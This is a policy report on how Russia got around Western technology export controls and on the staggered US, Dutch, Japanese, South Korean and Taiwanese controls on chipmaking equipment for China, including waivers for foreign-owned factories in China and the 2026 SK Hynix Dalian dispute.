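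Egorov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from customs records, which list both where a good was made and where it was last shipped from. Almost all the growth in sanctioned imports from friendlier countries came from goods made elsewhere, and about two-thirds came from goods made in countries that had banned their sale to Russia. Diversion was a bigger problem than backfill because the coalition was broad enough to leave Russia few good alternatives to the coalition's products.

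Backfill was still important for simpler goods. The July 2026 edition of the KSE Institute's *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) gives the example of static converters, which change electrical current from one form to another. Russia bought roughly equal amounts from China and the coalition in 2021, but by 2025 China supplied 95 per cent. China did not replace the coalition's processors in the same way. Most of that trade moved to Hong Kong, so Russia was probably still buying coalition chips through middlemen.

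Hong Kong became the largest source of tier 1 chips, but its monthly sales barely matched what the Netherlands alone had supplied before the war. China's share of all priority imports rose from about 25–30 per cent before the invasion to 75–85 per cent.

Turkey and Central Asia supplied much less than China. According to Commerce Department analyses cited by GAO, Central Asian exports of controlled goods to Russia rose sharply after the invasion and stayed above their earlier level through July 2023. Russia shares a customs union with Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that coalition exporters had redirected their former Russian trade through the union on a large scale, although the available records miss some of the trade within it. Network equipment was an exception, as Sweden, the United States and Latvia shipped more of it to union members.

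Coalition governments also left gaps by banning different goods and sanctioning different buyers. *Trade Sanctions against Russia* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) found substantial differences between the governments' lists of banned goods, despite efforts to coordinate them. Bilousova and colleagues found that the United States had sanctioned some major Russian importers that the EU and the United Kingdom had not.

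American pressure on banks could close a route that export controls had left open. In December 2023 the Biden administration threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Russian imports of tier 3.A electronics from India still rose from a monthly average of no more than about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July, and by September the imports had fallen to $7 million. Risinger and colleagues see the fall as evidence that the threat was powerful. In the economic model in *The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025), targeted sanctions on third-country firms likewise reduced Russia's imports of critical technology.

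### What Russia paid

Import values can hide a fall in quantities if prices rise. Chinese exports of ball bearings to Russia grew by 76 per cent in value between 2021 and 2024 but fell by 13 per cent in quantity, so Russia was paying about twice as much per bearing. The example, cited in *Despite their 'no limits' friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma 2025), comes from Bank of Finland research by Korhonen and Simola. Their paper *From sanctions to price surges* (2025) found large price rises even in goods from countries that had imposed no sanctions. The median price of sanctioned goods from China rose by 87 per cent over the same three years, compared with 9 per cent for sanctioned goods from other countries.

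In *Working Around Sanctions*, a study by the French research institute CEPII, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found that prices of priority goods from non-sanctioning countries rose by 122 per cent. Sellers' prices before freight and insurance rose by roughly 45 per cent, and the cost of getting the goods to Russia accounted for the rest.

Risinger and Hilgenstock compared what Russia and other customers paid China for goods with the same customs code. By 2025 Russia was paying about four times as much, a premium of about 300 per cent. This may be partly because Russia buys better or more specialised products, and it was already paying a premium in 2021. They found a much smaller premium over world prices across all of Russia's suppliers, which was below 50 per cent for most of the war and had recently declined.

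### The case that the controls failed

Russia still got much of what it needed. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that for 73 per cent of priority product codes, increased imports from non-sanctioning countries fully replaced the volumes lost from sanctioning ones. Russian weapons production also grew. Bilousova and colleagues cite Ukrainian government estimates that missile output rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to 115 by the end of 2023.

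The controls plainly failed if their goal was to stop Russia from making advanced weapons. Supporters judge them by a lower standard, asking whether Russia would have obtained more, sooner and for less money without them. Emlinger and Lefebvre share this view, arguing that sanctions imposed by only some countries can rarely stop trade but can force the target to buy from more expensive or less suitable suppliers.

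The evidence that Russia paid more is fairly strong. Commerce told GAO that Russia was paying more than twice as much for microelectronics as before the invasion. It also estimated that Russia fell $5 billion short of the critical imports it had probably wanted in 2023. The size of that shortfall depends on how much Commerce thought Russia wanted, and the department was judging its own policy. But the independent studies also found higher prices.

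The controls also hurt Russian companies. Egorov and colleagues found that firms that had relied on the banned imports lost 14 per cent of their revenue compared with other firms, and the loss lasted through 2023. The fall was about 20 per cent in science and technology. The value of the affected firms' government contracts fell by 31 per cent, which suggests the state did not offset their losses with new orders. Firms with a record of military-related contracts also lost revenue, although this does not measure how far their weapons output fell.

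There is less evidence on delay. Matthew Borman, who had negotiated many of the controls, told Federal News Network in *This fed is helping stop weapons from going towards Russia's war efforts* that components were costing more and "taking longer" to reach Russia, but he did not say how much longer.

The controls have raised Russia's costs, but the military effect depends on the product. A government at war may pay four times the usual price for a chip that makes up a tiny part of a missile's cost. The same markup is harder to absorb on machine tools, which are expensive and needed to expand production. Yet machine tools are the only tier in which the value of Russia's imports has risen since 2022.

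GAO found that the US agencies had never set measurable targets for the controls, so they could not fully assess their progress. GAO recommended that they set targets, and Commerce agreed.

### The coalition in 2025 and 2026

The United States kept its main controls on Russia after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 but did little to extend them. In December 2025 it still required a licence for every item on the Commerce Control List and for more than 2,600 other commercial and industrial goods, according to BakerHostetler's *Current State Of US Export Controls* (2025). The law firm listed only two key changes to the export controls that year.

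In September 2025 BIS eased the rules for Belavia, the Belarusian state airline. It allowed companies to service eight of the airline's Boeing aircraft and supply them with less sensitive parts, and it allowed the aircraft to fly to many countries, though not to Russia. BIS also briefly tightened its rules by extending Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended that measure in November 2025 for a planned year.

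*Dropping the Baton* (2025), by the minority staff of the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations Committees, accused the administration of failing to use sanctions and export controls to help end the war. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Failure to Effectively Use U.S. Sanctions and Export Controls Against Russia Alleged* (2025), the report alleged that the administration had immediately stopped the routine actions needed to keep up with Russian evasion. The report came from the president's Democratic opponents, but BakerHostetler's short list of changes is consistent with its charge about export controls. The Justice Department's task force for prosecuting Russia sanctions and export control cases also ended its work in February 2025.

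Washington added financial pressure in October 2025 with sanctions on the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil that also threatened foreign firms doing business with them, as FREE Policy Briefs' *U.S. Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil* explains.

The EU continued to target Russia's military suppliers. A package in April 2026 added 120 people and organisations to its sanctions list, including 56 linked to Russia's military industry, 17 of them outside Russia, according to the *Sanctions monitoring report April 2026* from Ukraine's Ministry of Economy (2026). The ministry's *Sanctions monitoring report July 2026* (2026) describes another EU package, agreed that month, with new restrictions on oil, gas and finance. The EU and the United Kingdom also worked to keep out fuel that other countries had refined from Russian crude, according to KSE Institute's *2026 Mid Year Assessment* (2026).

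In July 2026 the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan still shared a list of 50 priority codes. It is unclear whether their officials were still meeting as regularly as in 2023 and 2024.

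## October 2022 to 2025: the United States acts first on China, and the Netherlands and Japan follow in part

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, without a commitment from any ally to do the same. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own equipment controls nine to eleven months later. Both countries require licences for listed machines, but neither stops engineers from servicing machines already in Chinese factories or does much to keep parts from reaching Chinese equipment makers.

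### The American rule

BIS could enforce its chip controls largely through American law. Its October 2022 rule required a licence to send China the most powerful graphics processors, which developers use to train AI models, and computers containing them. Factories outside the United States made these processors, and no other government controlled their export, so BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to foreign goods made with American equipment. Since all chip factories use some of this equipment, the controls covered every such processor in the world, according to Rasser and Wolf's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022).

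Equipment was harder to control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed about 11 types of machine that only American firms made, said Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank. BIS also controlled items used for advanced chip production in China. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) says officials would presume denial of licenses for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for those owned by multinationals. A separate requirement covered items for developing or making chipmaking equipment in China. Estevez said this requirement would keep China from copying the tools it could no longer buy.

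The United States restricted its citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a law-journal article, explains that the restriction covered servicing a machine as well as arranging its shipment. ASML and the Chinese toolmaker Naura took American staff off some of their work almost immediately.

The equipment controls took effect on 7 October, the restriction on Americans on 12 October and the chip controls on 21 October.

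### Why Washington did not wait

The day before they published the rule, U.S. officials told reporters that they had no promises from allies, according to *U.S. aims to hobble China's chip industry with sweeping new export rules* (Nellis, Freifeld and Alper, 2022). One official conceded that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

American officials had been discussing equipment controls with The Hague and Tokyo since President Biden took office in January 2021, but by October 2022 they still had no agreement. Estevez said the United States went ahead without one because the rule was ready and because allies kept asking whether it had "skin in the game". He described restricting American companies first as a "down payment" to show that it did.

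Washington had also changed its aim. For years it had tried to keep China a couple of generations behind in chips. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Waiting would do more harm under that policy, because each new generation of chips that China bought would narrow the lead. Nvidia was about to release the H100, which was much faster than its predecessor. Rasser and Wolf argue that nobody could reliably predict when American leverage would be greatest, so it made little sense to delay the controls until a better moment.

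The first equipment controls were fairly safe from backfill because no foreign firm yet made the same machines. But Rasser and Wolf estimated that Tokyo Electron and ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, could produce substitutes within months. There was a precedent in the 1990s, when China launched a state chip project and Japanese, Dutch and German firms sold it sensitive equipment before American regulators had finished debating American companies' applications, according to CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*.

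Acting first created a diplomatic problem for the United States. BIS said it had briefed and consulted its allies, and Estevez said none of them was surprised. But BIS planned to ask them to adopt the specific controls it had just published. Elizabeth Economy, an adviser on China at the Commerce Department, later asked whether the United States was "coordinating, or informing its allies", according to NBR's *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*. For the Russia controls, American and European officials had gone through the technical descriptions together before anyone published a rule.

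Estevez offered the same reward as under the Russia controls, an exemption from the foreign direct product rule for countries with similar controls. The exemption was worth less this time because the October 2022 equipment list covered American-made machines. Most Dutch and Japanese machines remained free of American licensing whether or not their governments joined.

### The understanding of January 2023

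The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from selling extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, and it was willing to block sales to military users. But according to Rasser and Wolf, it did not share the American view that controls should start at 16- and 14-nanometre processors. Most chips at that level go into commercial products, and the danger the United States described was indirect: the machines make chips for computers that help design weapons. Japan was more sympathetic to the American view but had no reason to act unless the Dutch did.

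Raimondo expected agreement to take up to nine months, but it came sooner. Bloomberg reported in December 2022 that the Dutch and Japanese governments had agreed in principle to adopt controls, and they reached an understanding with the United States in late January 2023.

The three governments published no text of their understanding, no list of machines and no timetable. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the rules that followed and from the February 2023 testimony of Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, to a Senate committee. Wolf said the understanding would not restrict Dutch or Japanese citizens who supported advanced chip production in China, would not lead allies to list Chinese companies as the United States does, and included no controls aimed at China's production of chipmaking equipment. CSIS, which quotes the testimony, still calls the arrangement a "reported"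 deal. American regulations list the governments that joined the Russia coalition, but companies cannot look up what the Netherlands and Japan promised on China, or whether they agreed to tighten their rules when the United States did.

### The Dutch regulation

The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced the controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. The letter, published as Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), mentions talks with "international partners" but does not name China or the United States. It gives three aims for controls on chip technology: to keep Dutch goods out of weapons and other unwanted uses, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership.

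Schreinemacher would have preferred a multilateral control and promised to submit proposals to the Wassenaar Arrangement. But she expected little from them, since Russia could block any proposal, so she planned a national list in parallel. Other EU members could copy the list under the EU's dual-use regulation, though she doubted in the letter that many would, because few had companies making such equipment.

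The government published its regulation on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September 2023. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the text in the official gazette, covers:

- the more precise immersion DUV lithography machines, and any lithography machine with a light source below 193 nanometres
- machines that deposit certain metals in a transistor's gate, one atomic layer at a time
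- machines that grow thin crystal layers of silicon or silicon-germanium
- machines that fill very narrow gaps between metal wires with insulating material
- pellicles for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which are thin films that keep dust off the pattern, and the equipment to make them
- software, technology and specially designed parts for these items.

The lithography entry uses two tests to separate newer machines from older ones. The first is resolution, the size of the smallest feature a machine can print:

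resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. A typical dry machine using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres has a numerical aperture of 0.93, which gives a resolution of about 52 nanometres. An immersion machine uses the same light, but water between the lens and the wafer allows a numerical aperture of 1.35 and a resolution of about 36 nanometres. The regulation covers machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, so it applies to the immersion machine but not the dry one.

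The second test is overlay, which is how accurately a machine places a new pattern on top of an existing one. Overlay matters because factories without extreme-ultraviolet machines print their finest layers in several passes, and small alignment errors can ruin the chip. The 2023 limit was 1.50 nanometres. ASML said the regulation covered its NXT:2000i and later models. Its older immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, were slightly less precise and still did not need a Dutch licence.

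The Dutch government expected 24 applications at first and then 20 a year, whereas BIS had expected 2,000 a year from its rule on foreign-made goods for Russia. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since a single chipmaking machine can cost more than $100 million, but it shows how narrowly the Dutch had drawn their list, an approach Schreinemacher called "surgical".

The official reasons for the licence requirement were narrower than the aims in the minister's letter. According to the explanatory note, public security justifies the requirement because the machines can make chips for advanced weapons, so officials need to know the buyer and the intended use before a sale. The note does not give technological leadership, the letter's third aim, as a reason. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*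 (2023) calls the measure "country-neutral".

### Japan's 23 types of equipment

Japan announced its plan on 31 March 2023, and the controls took effect on 23 July. They required licences for 23 types of equipment: eleven for deposition, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. Japan's list covered many more steps in chip production than the first Dutch list, which is unsurprising given the range of machines Japanese companies make.

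Japan has a near or total monopoly on some of the listed tools, and CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* reports that the controls were expected to hamper new Chinese production of less advanced chips, at 14 and even 28 nanometres. The American rule deliberately did not restrict 28-nanometre production.

Like the Netherlands, Japan did not name a target. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then economy minister, said Japan had no particular country in mind and was meeting its responsibility as a technological nation to international peace. But Japan simplified the licensing procedure for 42 destinations, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, and required individual licences for others, including China.

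### What China bought in the meantime

Chinese chipmakers had several months' notice of the Dutch and Japanese rules and used it to stock up on equipment. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the machines were probably for ordinary chips that the controls did not target, so not all of the increase can be counted as stockpiling. The timing still suggests that the delay weakened the controls. The American rule, by contrast, had an immediate effect, with Chinese equipment imports down 40 per cent in November 2022.

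In late summer 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. SMIC reportedly used ASML's DUV machines along with advanced American tools. CSIS argues that China was able to acquire such equipment because allied controls were slow to start. The phone is weak evidence for that claim, because SMIC could have bought the machines before October 2022. The United States also left gaps in its own controls by licensing some sales of American equipment, and one observer quoted by CSIS complained that it was handing out licences "like they're candy".

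### Withdrawn licences and longer lists

The Dutch government first tightened its policy by partly revoking a licence for ASML to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, without changing the control list. ASML disclosed the revocation on 1 January 2024 and said it affected a small number of Chinese customers. Bloomberg reported that American officials had asked for some of the shipments to stop. The regulation allowed the government to withdraw a licence for reasons of foreign or security policy, even if the exporter had done nothing wrong.

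Washington had already acted on the older machines itself in October 2023, when BIS extended US licensing requirements to immersion machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. The rule covered machines with any American content, but exempted those from a country that had the same equipment on its own control list.

The Netherlands extended its licence requirement to ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines on 6 September 2024, effective the next day. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) uses the same overlay range as the US rule and predicts nine applications at first, then five a year. ASML said it would now apply for export licences for these machines in The Hague instead of Washington. The extension therefore changed who decided on these sales at least as much as which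 sales needed permission. The Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) stresses that officials would judge each application separately and that the measure was "not an export ban".

In April 2024 Japan also proposed licence requirements for four more technologies, including scanning electron microscopes used to analyse chips, and technology for gate-all-around transistors, the design used in the newest processors.

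The Dutch government published its next, broader extension on 15 January 2025, and it took effect on 1 April. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) adds machines for measuring and inspecting wafers, more deposition machines, cleaning machines, and software that corrects the patterns on DUV masks for distortions in printing. It also covers equipment that raises the hourly output of a controlled lithography machine by at least 1 per cent, because upgrading machines China already has can add capacity without the sale of a new scanner.

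In November 2025 the EU added the core of the 2023 Dutch regulation, including the newer immersion machines, to its common control list, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). All 27 members then had to require licences for those items, more than two and a half years after Schreinemacher's letter. The older immersion machines and most of the equipment added in 2025 remained under Dutch national control.

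### What the allied rules left out

The Dutch and Japanese governments controlled things, while the American rule also controlled buyers, uses and people.

| | United States | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Rules written for China | All countries, with simpler licensing for 42 destinations | All countries outside the EU |
| Listing of Chinese chipmakers | Yes | No; its list covers weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | No |
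| Unlisted items for an advanced chip factory | Licence needed | No general requirement | No general requirement |
| Servicing by its own nationals | Licence needed at advanced factories | No general requirement | No general requirement, but controls on some parts, software and technology |
| Items for Chinese toolmakers | Licence needed | Listed items only | Listed items only |
| Usual decision | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories | No presumption of denial | Case by case |

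The Dutch and Japanese rules do not name China, but this is probably the least important of these gaps. A country-neutral rule lets Dutch officials refuse every application to export to a Chinese factory, and it also covers a machine sent through Malaysia. However, the Dutch and Japanese rules do not commit officials to refusing applications, so a Dutch or Japanese exporter has more reason to apply than an American one.

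The gap in controls on buyers and uses is larger. Suppose SMIC, which is on the American Entity List, wants a dry lithography machine for a factory that makes 14-nanometre processors, where such machines print the less detailed layers. An American company would need a licence to supply any equipment for this factory. ASML would not need a Dutch licence, because the machine is not on the Dutch control list, and the sale could go ahead unless the machine fell under American jurisdiction.

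### Why servicing matters in a working factory

A ban on new machines limits how much a chip industry can grow. A ban on servicing can reduce what it already makes.

Rasser and Wolf call chipmaking machines "notoriously finicky". The machines hold wafers, lenses and light sources in position to within a few nanometres, and parts wear or drift out of alignment. Engineers recalibrate the machines, replace worn parts and install software. If an immersion lithography machine starts to misplace its patterns, more of the chips on each wafer fail, and the factory may have to stop the machine. Because each wafer goes through lithography many times, one idle machine can hold up the whole line. The manufacturer's engineers have much of the knowledge needed to fix it, and that knowledge is not in a manual.

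Rasser and Wolf therefore expected the restriction on Americans to do more damage to China's chip industry than its modest place in the rule might suggest. Estevez said its purpose was to make sure that no American could go and "calibrate the tool". But because it applied only to Americans, an ASML engineer with a US passport needed a licence to service a machine at an advanced Chinese factory, while a Dutch colleague on the same team did not. Tokyo Electron and ASM International also employed many engineers without American citizenship or residence. Such engineers could start to backfill the Americans' work the next day.

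The allies had a legal route to stop their citizens from helping China produce advanced chips. Like the United States, they can forbid their citizens to help build weapons of mass destruction. The United States reasoned that advanced chip production in China could support such weapons, because Chinese policy directs civilian technology to military use. CSIS found that none of the allied governments it studied interpreted its own law this way.

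The Dutch gap is smaller than Wolf's testimony might suggest, because the regulation covers specially designed parts for the listed machines and the software and technology needed to use them. Since 2024 it has followed the EU's definitions, under which "use" includes maintenance and repair, so an engineer who visits a Chinese factory may need a licence for a replacement part, a software update or technical data. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported that companies could previously export and maintain the older DUV machines without a licence. But the regulation does not forbid the work itself, so an engineer who brings no controlled items can still adjust the machine, and officials can license the parts.

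### Parts for China's own toolmakers

Parts also matter to companies such as Naura that want to replace foreign machines. A Chinese firm designing an etching machine needs pumps, valves, power supplies and sensors. The American rule requires a licence to send the firm these parts from the United States, whatever generation of chip the machine will make. The Dutch rule covers parts specially designed for machines on the Dutch list, so it does not cover a valve that fits many kinds of equipment, even if the exporter knows that a Chinese toolmaker will use it in a machine that competes with ASM International's.

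The American control was also incomplete because, as Rasser and Wolf note, it did not stop shipments of foreign-made parts to Chinese toolmakers from outside the United States. Japanese or German suppliers could keep selling, so the rule gave Chinese toolmakers a reason to buy from them.

### How Beijing answered

China directed its first complaints at the United States. Its commerce ministry said that the October 2022 rule threatened global supply chains, and its foreign ministry accused the United States of protecting its "technological hegemony". In November, Xi Jinping told Biden in Bali that a technology war and severed supply chains would serve nobody's interests. In December, China filed a case against the rule at the World Trade Organization.

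China also warned the allies. Tan Jian, its ambassador to the Netherlands, said that Dutch alignment with the United States would have consequences and that China "won't just swallow this", but declined to speculate about countermeasures. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their regulation and shortly before Japan's took effect, China announced that it would require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips.

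## South Korea and Taiwan: the same governments in both efforts

South Korea joined the Russia coalition eight days after Washington left it off the exclusion list, but it moved much more slowly on China. In July 2026 Seoul was still proposing controls on types of chipmaking equipment that the Netherlands had covered in 2023. Taiwan supported the Russia controls early, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers have factories in China that depend on American equipment, which gives Washington leverage over both governments that it never had in the Russian case.

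### South Korea's eight days

On 24 February 2022, the day the American rule took effect, the South Korean government opened a "Russia desk" to tell exporters which of their goods the rule covered. South Korean manufacturers use American technology and software in much of what they make, so many feared they would now need American licences.

The South Korean and American governments held a first working meeting on 1 March. American officials said that smartphones, cars and washing machines were outside the new restrictions unless they went to military users, according to Nation Thailand's *S. Korea says mobile phones, other consumer goods not under US' export* (2022). They also said they would consider shipments to South Korean-owned factories in Russia case by case. But they did not offer to exempt South Korea. Lee, in *Ministry of Industry Discloses US Commerce Department's Position*, reports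 that an exemption would require Seoul to impose its own controls at a level similar to those of the United States and its partners.

Yeo Han-koo, South Korea's trade minister, flew to Washington from a business trip in Mexico. On 3 March he met Don Graves, the US deputy commerce secretary, and a White House official, and they agreed to add South Korea to the list. BIS filed the rule the next day and made it effective immediately.

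South Korea had already banned exports to Russia of strategic items, its term for weapons and listed dual-use goods, and halted transactions with seven large Russian banks (Asia News Network, 2022). To get the exemption, it extended its controls to non-strategic goods. KED Global's *S.Korea exempt from US export control list on Russia* (2022) reports that Seoul would require permits to send these goods to Russia and would put 49 Russian organisations, including the defence ministry, on its export blacklist. The American list of military end users has the same number of organisations. Lee (2022), in *US*, reports that South Korea's trade ministry planned to publish a list of 57 controlled items that the United States had sent it.

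The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition to the List of Countries Excluded From Certain License Requirements* (2022) records South Korea's full exclusion. As with the first partners, the Bureau granted it in exchange for a commitment, before Seoul's new controls were in force.

The exemption probably mattered less to South Korean exporters than the alarm in Seoul suggested. Samsung sold more smartphones and televisions in Russia than any other company, and it led the home appliance market jointly with LG. KED Global reported that the car industry also welcomed the exemption. Yet American officials had said three days earlier that ordinary sales of these products did not need a licence. The rule mattered more for chips, telecommunications equipment and other listed technology, but even for these, BIS expected the exemption to reduce licence applications only slightly. Samsung suspended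 all shipments to Russia that weekend.

Yeo said South Korea made the agreement to act as a responsible member of the international community and to spare its companies uncertainty, according to *US Includes Korea in FDPR Exemption Countries* (Lee, 2022). The order of events supports both reasons. Seoul had banned strategic exports when it had no prospect of an exemption, but it agreed to control the 57 additional items only after Washington made this a condition.

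South Korea later did far more than it had promised in March 2022. In 2023 it added memory chips, machine tools, bearings, refining equipment and cars costing more than $50,000 to its export controls, according to Asia Economy's *Government to Reinstate Japan's White List from the 24th*. The law firm Yoon & Yang, in *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026), puts the number of non-strategic items that need a licence for Russia at 1,402, up from 57.

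### Taiwan's longer wait

Taiwan announced within days of the invasion that it would join the sanctions, but BIS did not add it to the exclusion list until February 2023, which shows that public support was not always enough to get a government onto the list. The delay left little room for sales that Washington wanted to stop, because the American rule for foreign-made goods still applied to Taiwanese chips during that year.

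### Factories in China and the American waivers

The October 2022 controls threatened South Korean and Taiwanese companies in a way the Russia rule had not. Samsung makes NAND memory, which keeps data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM, or working memory, in Wuxi. TSMC runs a foundry in Nanjing. All of these factories use American machines, and the new rule restricted those machines for any factory in China that made advanced chips, including foreign-owned ones.

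SK Hynix had already run into this problem in November 2021, when American restrictions stopped it from bringing extreme-ultraviolet lithography equipment into China to make its next generation of DRAM, according to an essay by the South Korean researcher Wonho Yeon in Allen's (2023) *The Post-October 7 World*, a CSIS collection on how allies saw the controls. The company had also agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's factory in Dalian, China, for $9 billion, and it took control shortly before the October 2022 rule.

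Seoul and Taipei wanted waivers for these plants, and Washington granted them because it feared that a sudden stoppage would disrupt the global chip supply. The terms have since become much tighter.

| Period | Terms for foreign-owned chip factories in China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to late 2023 | One-year reprieve for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, covering American equipment and technicians |
| Late 2023 to end of 2025 | Indefinite authorisation for Samsung and SK Hynix as "validated end users", a status that lets approved factories receive equipment without individual licences |
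| 2026 | Annual licences for certain equipment, with quantity limits and no upgrades or expansion |
| 2027 | SK Hynix still negotiating in November 2026 |

Commerce announced the withdrawal of the indefinite authorisations in 2025 and called them a "Biden-era loophole", according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The companies can keep their plants running under the annual licences, but having to reapply each year is a serious constraint on a memory factory, which needs new equipment every few years to remain competitive. Yeon warned in 2023 that, in the worst case, South Korean companies would have to leave China within three to five years, when their equipment needed upgrading.

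Samsung and SK Hynix are raising equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027 and upgrading production lines there, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026), published in August. It is unclear how this is compatible with licences that rule out upgrades. The companies may be using equipment they already have or equipment that does not need an American licence.

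### The Dalian dispute

SK Hynix tested the limits of the new terms in 2026. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, and wanted to help pay for them by making more memory in Dalian, which required additional American equipment.

SK Hynix and the Commerce Department disagreed about what counted as expansion. *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026) explains that the company wanted to fill an empty cleanroom it had already built. SK Hynix argued that Commerce should allow this because it was not a new facility. Commerce appeared to regard any additional output as an expansion.

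Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, attended an early meeting, where officials seemed eager for the New York investment. But in late October Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, repeated that the department did not want more American equipment going to China for upgrades or expansion. Commerce neither approved nor formally refused the licences. The company also needed the Treasury to waive restrictions on investment in China, and the Treasury was waiting for Commerce.

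Solidigm dropped the New York plan on 4 December 2026, when Commerce had still not granted the licences, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration. The delay was probably not the only cause, since one person familiar with the decision also cited a slowdown in the NAND market. Prices of all NAND products fell in November, and the research firm TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027.

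*US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (James Jungbok Lee, 2026) presents the dispute as a conflict between two American aims. Washington wants South Korean companies to build factories in the United States, but its controls on China reduce the revenue that could pay for those factories. Chinese state media made a similar argument in November and urged the companies to resist American pressure. But Commerce had a reason to refuse an exception for Dalian, which would have increased chip production in China and could have led other foreign chipmakers to ask for the same treatment.

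According to public accounts of the dispute, the Americans hoped to gain a factory in New York. Nobody reported that they had asked Seoul for tighter export controls in return for the licences, as they had over Russia in 2022.

### What South Korea controls itself

In March 2024, American officials separately asked Seoul to restrict exports to China of equipment and technology for making logic chips more advanced than 14 nanometres and DRAM more advanced than 18 nanometres, Fortune (2024) reported. These thresholds matched the American rules of 2022. The officials were also pressing allies to limit the servicing of Chinese companies' machines and the export of spare parts and chip chemicals. They hoped to reach an agreement with Seoul before a G7 summit in June.

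South Korea has no equivalent of ASML, but it was China's second-largest supplier of chipmaking materials and parts, after Japan. Its equipment makers, including Hanmi Semiconductor and Jusung Engineering, could replace some of the sales that American and Japanese firms lose.

Seoul did not agree by the summit. Officials worried that Beijing would penalise Samsung and SK Hynix, and the trade minister, Cheong In-kyo, said that any controls would take months and go through a multinational framework. Later in 2024, Seoul was asking Washington for incentives to restrict chip exports to China, according to the South China Morning Post. Asia Economy reported that when the United States exempted 33 countries from a new equipment rule that December, it left out South Korea because Seoul had not adopted equipment controls equivalent to the American ones.

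South Korea then began to tighten its list. In December 2024 it proposed requiring licences to export 21 advanced items, including quantum computers, very-low-temperature cooling systems and 3D printing, according to Asia Economy's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*. The trade ministry said many countries already had similar controls.

By mid-2026 the South Korean list also had national entries for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. On 13 July the government proposed to widen them from 1 September, as the law firm BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026) explains. Several of the additions, such as those for crystal-growth machines, pellicles and atomic layer deposition, closely resemble the first Dutch regulation. The proposal adds some lithography machines that the existing entries do not cover,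 and equipment for depositing cobalt, tungsten and ruthenium.

The proposal also tightens the control on AI chips. Under the earlier rule, a chip needed a licence only if it scored at least 6,000 on total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles, and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. A designer could avoid the control by slowing the connection. For example, a chip with a score of 7,000 and a connection of 500 gigabytes a second did not need a licence. It would need one under the proposal, which counts only the performance score. The United States had dropped its own connection-speed test in October 2023, after Nvidia sold China a processor designed to fall below it.

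Seoul has therefore matched part of the American equipment list and moved towards the American approach to AI chips. None of the changes that BKL highlights restricts memory chips, South Korea's most important product.

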